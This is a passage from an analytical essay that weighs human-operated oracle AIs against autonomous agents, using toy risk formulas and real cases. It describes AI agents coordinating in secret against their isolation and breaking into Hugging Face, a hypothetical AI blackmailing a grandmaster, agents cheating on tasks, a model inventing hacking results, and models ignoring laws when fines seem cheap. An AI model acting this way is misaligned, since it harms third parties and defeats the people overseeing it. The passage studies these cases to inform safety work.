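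Several people replied that a chess program is safe because it considers only chess. Its programmers can describe the board and the aim completely. A general AI with the goal of winning and knowledge of the outside world would have other options. One commenter imagined it telling the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, so that the grandmaster would realise someone knew about his affair and lose on purpose.

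Ngo asked how agent-like the first AI able to do each task would have to be, without disputing what a powerful general agent might do. Humans are bad at chess compared with what is possible, so a fairly simple program can beat them, and Ngo thought humans might be bad at cancer research too.

Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Founding a company is hard and involves many other people, while proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but can be done in isolation. Ngo had guessed that the argument would fail for the Riemann hypothesis as well.

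Soares thought that large real-world tasks would bring the agent back. Even in chess, an oracle can't usefully write out a whole game in advance, because each move depends on the opponent's replies. He expected an oracle facing a harder task to do one of four things:

- find no plan
- run out of time or memory
- propose running another reasoning system that can respond to events
- ask the operator for regular reports and give one step at a time, often without the operator being able to see why

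An oracle that returns nothing is useless. If it proposes another AI, people have to make that AI safe. If it gives one step at a time, Soares thought that calling it an oracle offered only false comfort. The plant manager who returns every month with new figures is getting advice one step at a time, but can at least stop between steps. Soares conceded that curing cancer might not require any of this, because a lot of fast trial and error might be enough.

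### How ambitious a request has to be

Bensinger limited his claim to superhumanly ambitious goals, and nobody in these discussions could say exactly where those begin. Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI at the level of a village idiot, trained only in subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world by giving answers. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo later called it suspicious that the things beyond Yudkowsky's line are ones Einstein can do but most people can't.

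The weights suggest, roughly, that seizing resources is worth the extra length only when short, dull plans fail. For the plant manager's request, "service the pumps every seven weeks" is a short plan that works. A plan that began by taking over the power company would be much longer and hardly more likely to save a tenth of the costs, so here the weighting counts against it. Bensinger's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from an ordinary request. A pump may still leak under the new schedule, but the manager can try it on one pump first.

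A request can also become ambitious without anyone noticing. "Cut costs as far as possible" has no natural stopping point, unlike "cut costs by a tenth", and each further saving has to come from something less obvious. Veedrac's user got an ordinary answer at first, and was offered the program only after asking for a better one. The factory's owners could ask for a fixed saving and stop there, but they would give up any savings that only the oracle could have found, and those savings may be why they wanted an oracle.

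## The case that the human is itself a source of danger

So far the plant manager has been a decent person who sometimes misses things. *Thinking inside the box*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*, describes an oracle's operators less favorably, as prone to error, hungry for power and open to manipulation. It also warns that an oracle directed by its creators can give them great power directly.

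These weaknesses affect different parts of the earlier formula, H = n × h × (1 − d × r) × s. An operator whom the AI has manipulated no longer sees what is wrong with a plan, which lowers d, the chance of detection. A careless operator turns some harmless plans into harmful acts, which in effect raises h, the share of plans that are harmful. An operator who wants power also raises h by asking for harmful plans, and knowingly carries them out, so r, the chance of refusal, is zero for those plans.

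A dishonest manager can easily do more harm than an honest one prevents. In the earlier example, an honest manager let through 0.28 harmful plans per thousand, compared with one per thousand under an autonomous agent. If the manager also asks for something harmful once in every hundred requests, another ten harmful plans per thousand go ahead, roughly ten times as many as under an autonomous agent working for honest owners.

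### The dictator's oracle

In the 2012 forum discussion of Karnofsky's post on tools and agents, people argued about a mad dictator who asks a hugely capable AI for the best way to take over the world. One commenter thought she would still be less dangerous than an autonomous agent with the same ambition, because she thinks at human speed, will die one day and can't improve her own mind without limit. Someone might also assassinate her before she succeeded, and her victims would have time to notice the plan and react.

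Another commenter replied that the dictator could ask the AI to help with most of these weaknesses. It could plan her protection, and she would need fewer human advisers and managers, so fewer people could betray her. It could suggest treatments to lengthen her life, and perhaps ways to improve her thinking. On this view, the AI lacks only the ability to choose goals, and the dictator chooses them for it, so the AI would be no safer than she is. Running it as a tool would be safer than running it as an agent only if the agent would be less trustworthy than the dictator.

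The same commenter conceded that the tool has one advantage. Somebody could take it from the dictator and use it for something else, and she might not think to ask the AI how to prevent that. An agent with its own plans for the world would probably have thought about how to prevent it.

Part of the disagreement was about what a tool does. The second commenter had in mind something that takes over the world on command, as a can opener opens a can. An oracle only gives directions, so the dictator would need many people to follow them, and some might refuse. The argument is therefore weaker against an oracle than against that kind of tool, but it still makes the right comparison, between the person's trustworthiness and the AI's.

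### Four combinations of aims

The AI and the operator can each have good or bad aims. Having good aims here means wanting outcomes that the people affected could accept, though an AI or operator with good aims can still make mistakes. For a fair comparison, the autonomous agent here takes its orders from the same person who would otherwise operate the question-answering AI.

| AI's aims | Person's aims | Safer arrangement | Main reason |
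| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | Pair, slightly | The operator may catch the AI's honest mistakes, though an agent can react faster in an emergency |
| Bad | Good | Pair | The operator may recognise a harmful plan and refuse it |
| Good | Bad | Autonomous agent | The agent can refuse a bad order |
| Bad | Bad | Pair, slightly | The operator will still refuse plans that would hurt the operator |

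Most writing on oracles, AIs that only answer questions, is about a bad AI and a good operator, where the human check is most useful. When the AI is good and the operator is bad, an AI that acts on its own is less dangerous than an oracle. Suppose the manager wants to dump used solvent in the river at night. If a well-meaning AI runs the valves, it can refuse to open them and might also tell the owners.

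A manager who wanted to dump solvent in a river would ask an oracle when the river runs fastest and what is the smallest amount of solvent the inspectors' test can detect. Both questions have true answers, and an honest inspector might ask them too, so an oracle that only reports truths may have no grounds for withholding them. The Scientist AI's lack of aims was meant to stop it from proposing harm for reasons of its own, but it also leaves the AI with no reason to object when someone else intends harm.

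An oracle with good aims could decline to help a manager who wants to drain a tank of something harmful. But it sees only the questions, and the manager can spread them over several conversations so that none looks suspicious. An agent sees more of the plan, because at some point somebody must tell it to open the valve. The manager could still lie and tell it that the tank holds rainwater. The manager could also open the valve by hand, so the agent's refusal matters most when a harmful plan needs something that only the AI can do.

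There is a more serious difficulty with relying on the agent's conscience. An agent that can refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones, and the owners may be unable to tell which kind they have. If they remove the manager to guard against a crook, they lose their protection against a bad AI. A rough inequality shows when keeping the manager is the safer choice:

**p ÷ (1 − p) × L > q ÷ (1 − q) × M**

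- p is the chance that the AI has bad aims.
- q is the chance that the person has bad aims.
- L is the extra harm the agent does, compared with the pair, when only the AI is bad.
- M is the extra harm the pair does, compared with the agent, when only the person is bad.

The inequality is not from a published source. It treats the two "slightly" rows as ties and assumes that a bad AI is no more likely than a good AI to have a bad operator. If p is 1% and q is 5%, the pair is safer only if L is more than about 5.2 times M. L could well be that large, since a hostile AI with direct control of a factory, or of much more than a factory, might do far more damage than a manager dumping solvent. But if the operator is a dictator, M could be enormous too.

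The spread of an arrangement also affects these two chances differently. A thousand factories that run the same model share its aims, good or bad, but each has its own manager. If one manager in a thousand is crooked, the chance that at least one of the factories has a crooked manager is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Some misuse is then more likely than not, though most of it would probably stay local, while a fault in the model's aims would be present in all the factories at once.

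### When the human supplies the aims

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI could endanger humanity's survival or future prospects if it could outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let it do. One reply is that a human could supply the last two of these abilities.

This argument adapts a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, people included, into paperclips. In the new version, the AI is superb at production but plans poorly and understands little about power. A person writes the plans, guides the AI through the critical moments, hides what it is doing and expands its use. Everyone else permanently loses any say over the future, just as they would if the AI had planned it all. Stuxnet, the computer program that the United States developed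 to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent. It had no aims, and people did the years of planning and intelligence work behind it.

An obvious objection is that this only moves the agency from one place to another. If the human plans and the AI executes, the two together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so his account already covers them. The defence is that the human-directed case differs in ways that matter in practice:

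- **Prevention.** Police, treaties and controls on access already exist for restraining people, while preventing an AI from developing dangerous aims is an unsolved technical problem.
- **Detection.** A person and an AI working together have to exchange messages and move resources, which outsiders can notice. A deceptive AI can keep its scheming inside its own workings.
- **Scale.** One person can direct only so many AI systems, a limit that autonomous agents don't have.

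This is a fair answer to the charge of relabelling, but all three differences make the human-directed danger look easier to manage, so they are reasons to prefer pairing a human with an AI that only answers questions. The argument for worrying more about the human depends on timing. If capability alone is enough for this kind of catastrophe, it could become possible years before anyone builds an AI with dangerous aims of its own. Methods for giving AI good aims might then arrive too late to help, and many of them wouldn't restrain a human.

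An oracle also reverses the roles in the paperclip story, where the human plans and the AI acts. A would-be dictator with an oracle therefore needs less strategic talent, so more people could try to seize power. However, the dictator also needs more people to carry out the plans, and their actions leave evidence.

### Bengio's change of ranking

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some people might release a dangerous AI on purpose, for profit or because they would like AI to replace humanity. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio described how a small group could use AI to build a dictatorship that eventually covers the world, and called this "probably even more likely" than loss of control.

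When Wiblin asked about it, he said the reason was that he now saw a way to avoid losing control of AI, at least unintentionally. Fortune (2026) had already quoted him in January as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. In the terms of the inequality, his estimate of p has fallen and his estimate of q has not changed. Anyone who doubts that his design will work, or expects it to arrive too late, has less reason to accept the new ranking.

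Bengio also has reasons that don't depend on his own research. He expects AI to help rulers watch their populations, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents and develop weapons, and he thinks this would make their regimes much harder to remove than the fascist and Soviet ones. He also says that the mathematical guarantees he hopes to give cover only what an AI does of its own accord. Somebody could still remove the safeguards, or tell an AI to fend for itself, which he considers equally dangerous. That would start as human misuse, even if it led to an AI that nobody controlled.

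His ranking compares two kinds of harm. It doesn't show whether an oracle or an agent is safer, since a dictator could use either. But it does mean that a safety case for an oracle and its human operator has to cover bad operators as well as bad plans.

### Two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes covert campaigns run from Russia and Iran with some help from ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. In both, people who knew about the deception asked ChatGPT the questions, and others who didn't know about it helped spread the results.

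The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to small outlets, and placed almost 100. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles under four of the names. The operators also posted under one invented journalist's name on the American site Daily Kos, in a section that staff don't review before publication. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that the articles became more frequent after the war between the United States and Iran began.

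The Russian campaign involved more unwitting people. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) recounts that operatives posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. By the operatives' account, some schools complied and sent photographs. Press stories about the events followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

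The same operatives ran a research centre in Latin America under a false identity and paid real researchers to work there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports OpenAI's view that the researchers worked in good faith and that much of what the centre published was their own original research. ChatGPT's output included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

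The operators' consciences plainly did not stop any of this. The other people had little chance to stop it, because each saw only one piece: a letter from the education authority, a research job, a readable article from a freelancer. ChatGPT was in a similar position if it was given a draft about the war and asked to improve the English. The harm lay largely in the false byline, which need not appear in an editing request.

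Human involvement also seems to have made the campaigns more effective. OpenAI found that efforts to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts, NPR reports. According to Antoniuk, the Iranian operators' AI-written comments attracted few likes or replies, while one of the outlets that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. An editor's acceptance probably makes an article more credible than a stranger's comment. But an autonomous agent could write to the same editors, so this advantage isn't unique to an AI working with a human.

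The case is modest evidence about oracles. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, some of which exaggerated their successes, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. People seem to have done the planning. OpenAI judged that the campaigns closely resembled complex ones from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than that for the Iranians, because it helped them write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thought they would have struggled a lot more a few years ago.

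### Limiting access and filtering answers

Defenders of pairing a human with an oracle can reply that society doesn't have to give an oracle to everyone who wants one. In 2012, Karnofsky argued similarly that the right response to people who might launch an agent to grab power was security against them, since they would be unlikely to use anyone's theory of safe AI. The same reasoning applies to people who would misuse an oracle.

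OpenAI already limits access, with partial success against the influence campaigns. The company doesn't allow people in Russia to use its models, but the operatives got round this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about fifteen months before it announced the bans. However, the company could see what the operators typed. Linvill remarked that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, as many people do, and that this helped to get them caught. No company can see what an operator types into a downloaded model running on a private computer.

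A filter can block harmful answers that an oracle has no grounds to refuse. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a separate AI without goals that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. They designed it mainly to check agents, but the same test could apply to an oracle's answers. The filter could then withhold some true answers even if the oracle remained indifferent to how people use them.

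An operator whose harmful request is blocked by a filter can reword it and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the operator has a 52% chance of succeeding within seven attempts. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 27%, at least until the operator opens another account. Filters and access limits therefore work much better together. Neither helps much with questions like the one about the river inspectors' test, where the right answer depends on who is asking.

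Both measures also depend on whoever runs the oracle, and *Thinking inside the box* warns about creators as well as customers. A dictator who owns the oracle decides who may use it and what the filter blocks. Bengio proposes a political response, in which countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. He would start with a group of willing countries, so that no single party could decide alone what to do with AI.

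## How far the human limits speed and scale

Anyone who carries out an oracle's answers has to read them, give orders and sleep. This slows down a dictator who owns the oracle as well as an honest plant manager. In the invented factory figures, this delay cut the daily harm by a factor of fifty, far more than the manager's judgement did.

### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the gain in speed when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work goes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

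**1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)**

Suppose that planning and making one change at the factory used to take eight hours. The manager spent 24 minutes of that, or 5%, reading the finished plan, phoning the supplier and rewriting the schedule. Analysts did the rest, which the owners now give to an oracle. Here p is 0.95, so even an instant oracle can't speed up the whole job more than 20 times. The manager still spends 24 minutes on each change, so he or she can handle at most 20 in an eight-hour day.

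| Speed of the oracle compared with the analysts | Changes per day with the manager | Manager's share of the time | Changes per day without the manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 34% | 10.5 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 84% | 105 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 98% | 1,053 |

The last column is for the case where software makes each change instantly. The figures in the bottom row are close to those in the earlier example, where the pair carried out 20 plans a day and the agent carried out 1,000.

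Removing the manager would raise output by only 5% at the analysts' speed, but would multiply it by about 54 with the fastest oracle. The faster the oracle, the more output is lost by keeping the manager, which adds to the competitive pressure to drop the human step. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of a program's delay, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed.

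Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. Somebody usually has to do the experiment by hand, although robots now run some experiments around the clock (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

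The cap of 20 plans a day holds for one manager who spends the full 24 minutes on each. The owners can raise it by hiring more managers. The manager can also raise it by reading less of each plan, and at two minutes per plan can get through 240 in a day.

### What a delay is worth

Slowness helps most when harm starts small and is noticed soon. Suppose a new solvent damages the pump seals and the first leak appears after 30 days. By then the pair has got through another 600 plans and the agent another 30,000. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the agent has probably done about 30 other harmful things, while the pair has done 0.17 on average, so most likely none. When the leak prompts an investigation, the pair's owners have much less to find and fix.

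Nobody can put a catastrophe right afterwards, so the calculation changes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and the manager stops 72% of those. Let c be the chance that any one plan is catastrophic and goes ahead, which is 0.0001 for the agent and 0.000028 for the pair. If the plans are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N plans is:

**1 − (1 − c)^N**

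| Plans | Time the pair needs | Chance of catastrophe, pair | Time the agent needs | Chance of catastrophe, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 days | 2.8% | 1 day | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 days | 24% | 10 days | 63% |
| 100,000 | 13.7 years | 94% | 100 days | 99.995% |

The agent reaches a 50% chance of a catastrophe in about a week, while the AI and the human who carries out its answers take nearly three and a half years to reach it. If nothing else changes, the slower pace only delays the harm.

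Three and a half years can greatly reduce the danger if people use the time to make the plans safer. Suppose engineers halve the rate of catastrophic plans every 50 days. The pair can expect 0.028 catastrophes in the first 50 days, 0.014 in the next 50, then 0.007, and so on. Even if the factory runs forever, these add up to 0.056, which means a 5.4% chance of ever having a catastrophe. The agent carries out 50,000 plans in its first 50 days, so it has a 99.3% chance of a catastrophe before engineers first halve the rate.

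The result is different if the engineers learn mainly from the number of plans they have seen, not from the time that passes. If they halve the rate after every 1,000 plans, they improve the agent fifty times as quickly as they improve the pair. The agent's chance of ever having a catastrophe is then 18%, compared with the same 5.4% for the pair, and the whole difference is due to the manager's refusals. So slowness protects people when learning takes calendar time, such as when someone has to take a pump apart, wait for a test result or get a new rule agreed.

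People also need warnings they can learn from before a catastrophe happens, and the manager provides one by refusing a catastrophic plan. With these figures, there is a 72% chance that the first catastrophic plan produces a warning and no damage. An agent whose plans nobody checks gives no such warnings, though people may learn from its smaller accidents instead.

The extra time that a human's slower pace gives for catching mistakes sometimes helps very little. If the first plan lets solvent seep into groundwater and nobody notices for twenty years, the human and the AI will have carried out 146,000 plans by then, at twenty a day. A slower pace also doesn't help against a plan that does all its damage in one step.

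The owners could get the same delay without employing a manager. A software limit of 20 plans a day would slow the agent fiftyfold, to the speed of the pair. The limit wouldn't lapse through tiredness or neglect, but it also wouldn't involve any check of the plans, so the owners would lose the benefit of the manager's refusals. It would also be easier to undo, because the owners could remove it in a second but couldn't make a careful manager work fifty times as fast.

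### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 an error in an automated trading system cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The system, ordinary software with no AI, split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

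Knight began installing new code on the system's eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that no longer detected when an order was complete. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error caused by the faulty installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

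In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. A human broker making one trade every ten seconds, without a break, would have needed more than a year to make as many. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

Senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the system kept sending orders, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then developed the same fault as the eighth.

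At Knight, software made the mistaken trades, and the firm lost money while people worked out what was wrong. If people had made the trades, they would have worked slowly enough for somebody to notice the mistake. An autonomous agent with a human standing by to switch it off has the same weakness as Knight. An AI that only answers questions, paired with a human who carries out its answers, is safer in this respect because the person who has to notice a problem also works at a pace that limits the damage.

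The case also shows that extra time helps only if someone uses it to check for problems. Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the episode. It also faulted Knight for having no automatic cut-off. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. Since the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, a working cut-off might have tripped almost at once, long before a person could have understood the problem.

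### Five days at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the pace of events from the agents' messages and records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage in an internal OpenAI system, and OpenAI starts a security investigation |
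| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and its researchers begin launching tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July, 17:00 | Some agents are exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart |
| 8 July, 23:00 | One agent sets up what becomes the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working login details for Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent gets data out of a Hugging Face server |
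| 11 July, 16:00 | Agents can run their own programs on the company's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds.

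People could hardly have carried out this attack as quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the break-in. If a person had needed five minutes to carry out each one, the attack would have taken about 177 eight-hour working days. An attacker could still finish in one day, but would first have to recruit about 177 people.

Finding out what had happened was also slow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to study the records. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents made errors, but the investigators judged that they couldn't have done the work in that time without them. When agents act this fast, people may still be investigating one batch of actions long after the next has begun.

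The days before the attack show why it is risky to rely on delay alone. Agents had already used the same internal system to leave each other messages in June. After the outage, OpenAI paused a number of tests, fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and restarted with an empty system, but the fix didn't cover the messaging. The first restarted agents in METR's records began running at about 21:00 on 7 July, and within 20 hours some agents were using the system to communicate again.

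METR's findings are better evidence of how quickly agents can do harm than of how often they will. OpenAI was running a hacking test with some of the usual safeguards off, and many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.

### A few minutes of approval

A human step that comes up only every few hours slows a system very little. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at peak rates of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to a break-in and the choice of which data to take.

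In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the person's shortest times go with Claude's shortest and the longest with the longest, the person took 3% to 5% of the time on each job. That is close to the manager's 5%, so Amdahl's law sets a similar cap, and a faster AI could still speed up these jobs by at most 19 to 31 times. Someone who is needed for only ten minutes in every 250 could also keep 25 jobs going at once.

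The operators spent some of their time checking Claude's claims so that the attack would work better. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more reliable AI would need less checking, so the human step would take even less time.

With an oracle, the hackers would have had to run every scan and type every command themselves. That would have made them much slower, unless one of them wrote a program to pass the oracle's answers straight to the computers.

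### Skill, money and hands

A plan may also need skills, money or workers that the operator doesn't have. The best evidence on skill comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice helps beginners do difficult laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

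Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference, and the trial can't rule out that AI doubles the success rate. But the people with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

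Beginners gain much more from AI in computer-based work than in hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models can do even better on their own. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Much of the value of a good answer seems to be lost when a beginner tries to carry it out.

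However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The beginners' lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the original result probably understates what a current oracle could do for a beginner. It is uncertain by how much, because the new analysis compares the advice and not what beginners managed to do with it.

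Greater skill may not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a hypothetical future trial result, in which AI made beginners five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trial is weaker evidence about skilled operators. A trained virologist already has the practical knowledge that these beginners lacked, and may mainly need better ideas, which an oracle can supply. The need for skill is therefore a weak protection against the people who could already do the most harm.

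Neither the pair nor the agent can spend more money than it has, but for the pair, a shortage of money also tends to bring in other people. A manager who can spend $50,000 without approval has to take a $5 million plan to the owners, who may ask what it is for. The oracle can raise this limit by recommending profitable changes. If the amount the manager can spend grows by 5% a month as a result, it reaches $5 million in just under eight years, or in about two years at 20% a month.

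A lone operator has a harder time finding workers than an agent does. A manager who wants to rewrite a thousand schedules has to find people to help, while an agent with enough computing power can start more copies of itself. The copies can also manage each other. In the Hugging Face attack, METR found that one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that received them passed work on to others. But if a plan needs someone to carry drums of solvent across a yard, an agent without robots has to hire people too.

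### Many operators, one oracle

An oracle with millions of users can have fast, widespread effects even if each user is slow. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of Google Maps and Waze, whose advice so many drivers follow that it changes the traffic. Their advice can even make journeys in an area slower overall, because the quickest route for each driver may become jammed when everyone takes it. A driver who checks the map carefully won't foresee this, since the suggested route looks sensible for one car.

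If 10,000 factories each have a manager who carries out 20 of the same oracle's plans a day, the managers carry out 200,000 plans a day in total. At the rates in the earlier table, one manager working with the oracle would take almost 14 years to reach a 94% chance of catastrophe, while all 10,000 together would take half a day.

That calculation assumes that errors in different plans are independent, but managers who use the same oracle share its mistakes. Suppose all 10,000 managers ask how often to service the same kind of pump. If each asked a different human consultant, and one consultant in 10,000 gave dangerous advice, about one factory would get it. If they all asked one oracle with a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerously wrong about this pump, almost certainly no factory would get dangerous advice, but in the rare case that the oracle was wrong, all 10,000 would. The average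 number of factories with dangerous advice is the same, but 10,000 factories needing rescue in the same week would overwhelm a repair firm that could handle one.

An advantage of having many operators is that one of them may catch bad advice early and warn the others. If each manager has an independent 72% chance of stopping the advice, about 2,800 factories still follow it, but there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the first five managers stops it. A warning helps only if the managers have a way to pass it on and most of them have not yet acted, so acting slowly is useful because it gives the warning time to spread.

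The managers' chances of catching bad advice may not be independent, though. They probably had similar training and read the same manuals, and the oracle may give them all the same convincing explanation. If the advice fools the first manager for those reasons, it will probably fool the next four. In the extreme case, where they all accept it or all reject it, five managers are no more likely to catch it than one.

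### A thousand targets in a day

An AI can also regain scale when people approve its suggestions very quickly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average, during the war that began in February 2026.

The 86 seconds would be the time for each decision only if one person approved every target. The number of approvers is unknown, and it makes a large difference:

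**time per target = approvers on duty × 86,400 seconds ÷ targets per day**

Ten people on duty at all times would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and a hundred would have had nearly two and a half hours. Giving every target the 24 minutes that the plant manager gives a plan would have required 17 people on duty at all times. Staff may have examined some targets before the war began, which would have given them longer. But if several people had to approve each target in turn, the same staff would have had less time for each decision.

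One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right about the warnings, someone noticed a problem in time, but the people who could have stopped the strike didn't act on it.

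## How far the human's own values act as a brake

If the American officials are right about the Minab strike, someone saw the problem, and people who could have stopped it went ahead anyway. In the formula, this is a failure of refusal, r.

A plant manager who reads a plan to release solvent may refuse because it seems wrong. The manager may also fear being caught and fined or imprisoned, or breathing the fumes if the solvent gives off poisonous ones. These motives apply to different plans. Concern for the manager's own safety doesn't protect a village thirty miles downstream. Fear of punishment works only when the act is illegal and somebody is likely to find out. Conscience applies to the most plans, but its strength varies a lot from person to person.

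Refusing can also cost a manager money. Suppose the owners would fire a manager who refused, at a cost of $60,000 in lost wages, while obeying would carry a 10% risk of a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $20,000, so refusing is the better choice only if the manager would give up more than $40,000 to avoid acting against conscience. If the risk of the fine rises to 40%, the expected fine is $80,000, and refusing is the better choice even for a manager with no moral objection.

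An AI can't lose wages, damage its lungs or get a criminal record, so its refusals have to come from its training or its instructions. Telling it about a penalty can make it less likely to obey a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant and told them about a law requiring certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. Nine of the twelve models still obeyed at least 84% of the time. People sometimes react the same way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of a day-care centre where more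 parents collected their children late after the centre introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

### Instructions to cheat

The most direct comparison of people and models is in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025). They asked 390 people to write instructions for how someone else should report ten die rolls on their behalf. The writer earned one cent for each point reported, and so earned the most if the agent doing the reporting always reported a six. Another 975 people acted as agents. Each received four sets of instructions and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer had wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions.

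A further experiment used tax declarations instead of dice. The writers earned money by sorting numbers, and the agents, 869 of them human, declared that income. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross.

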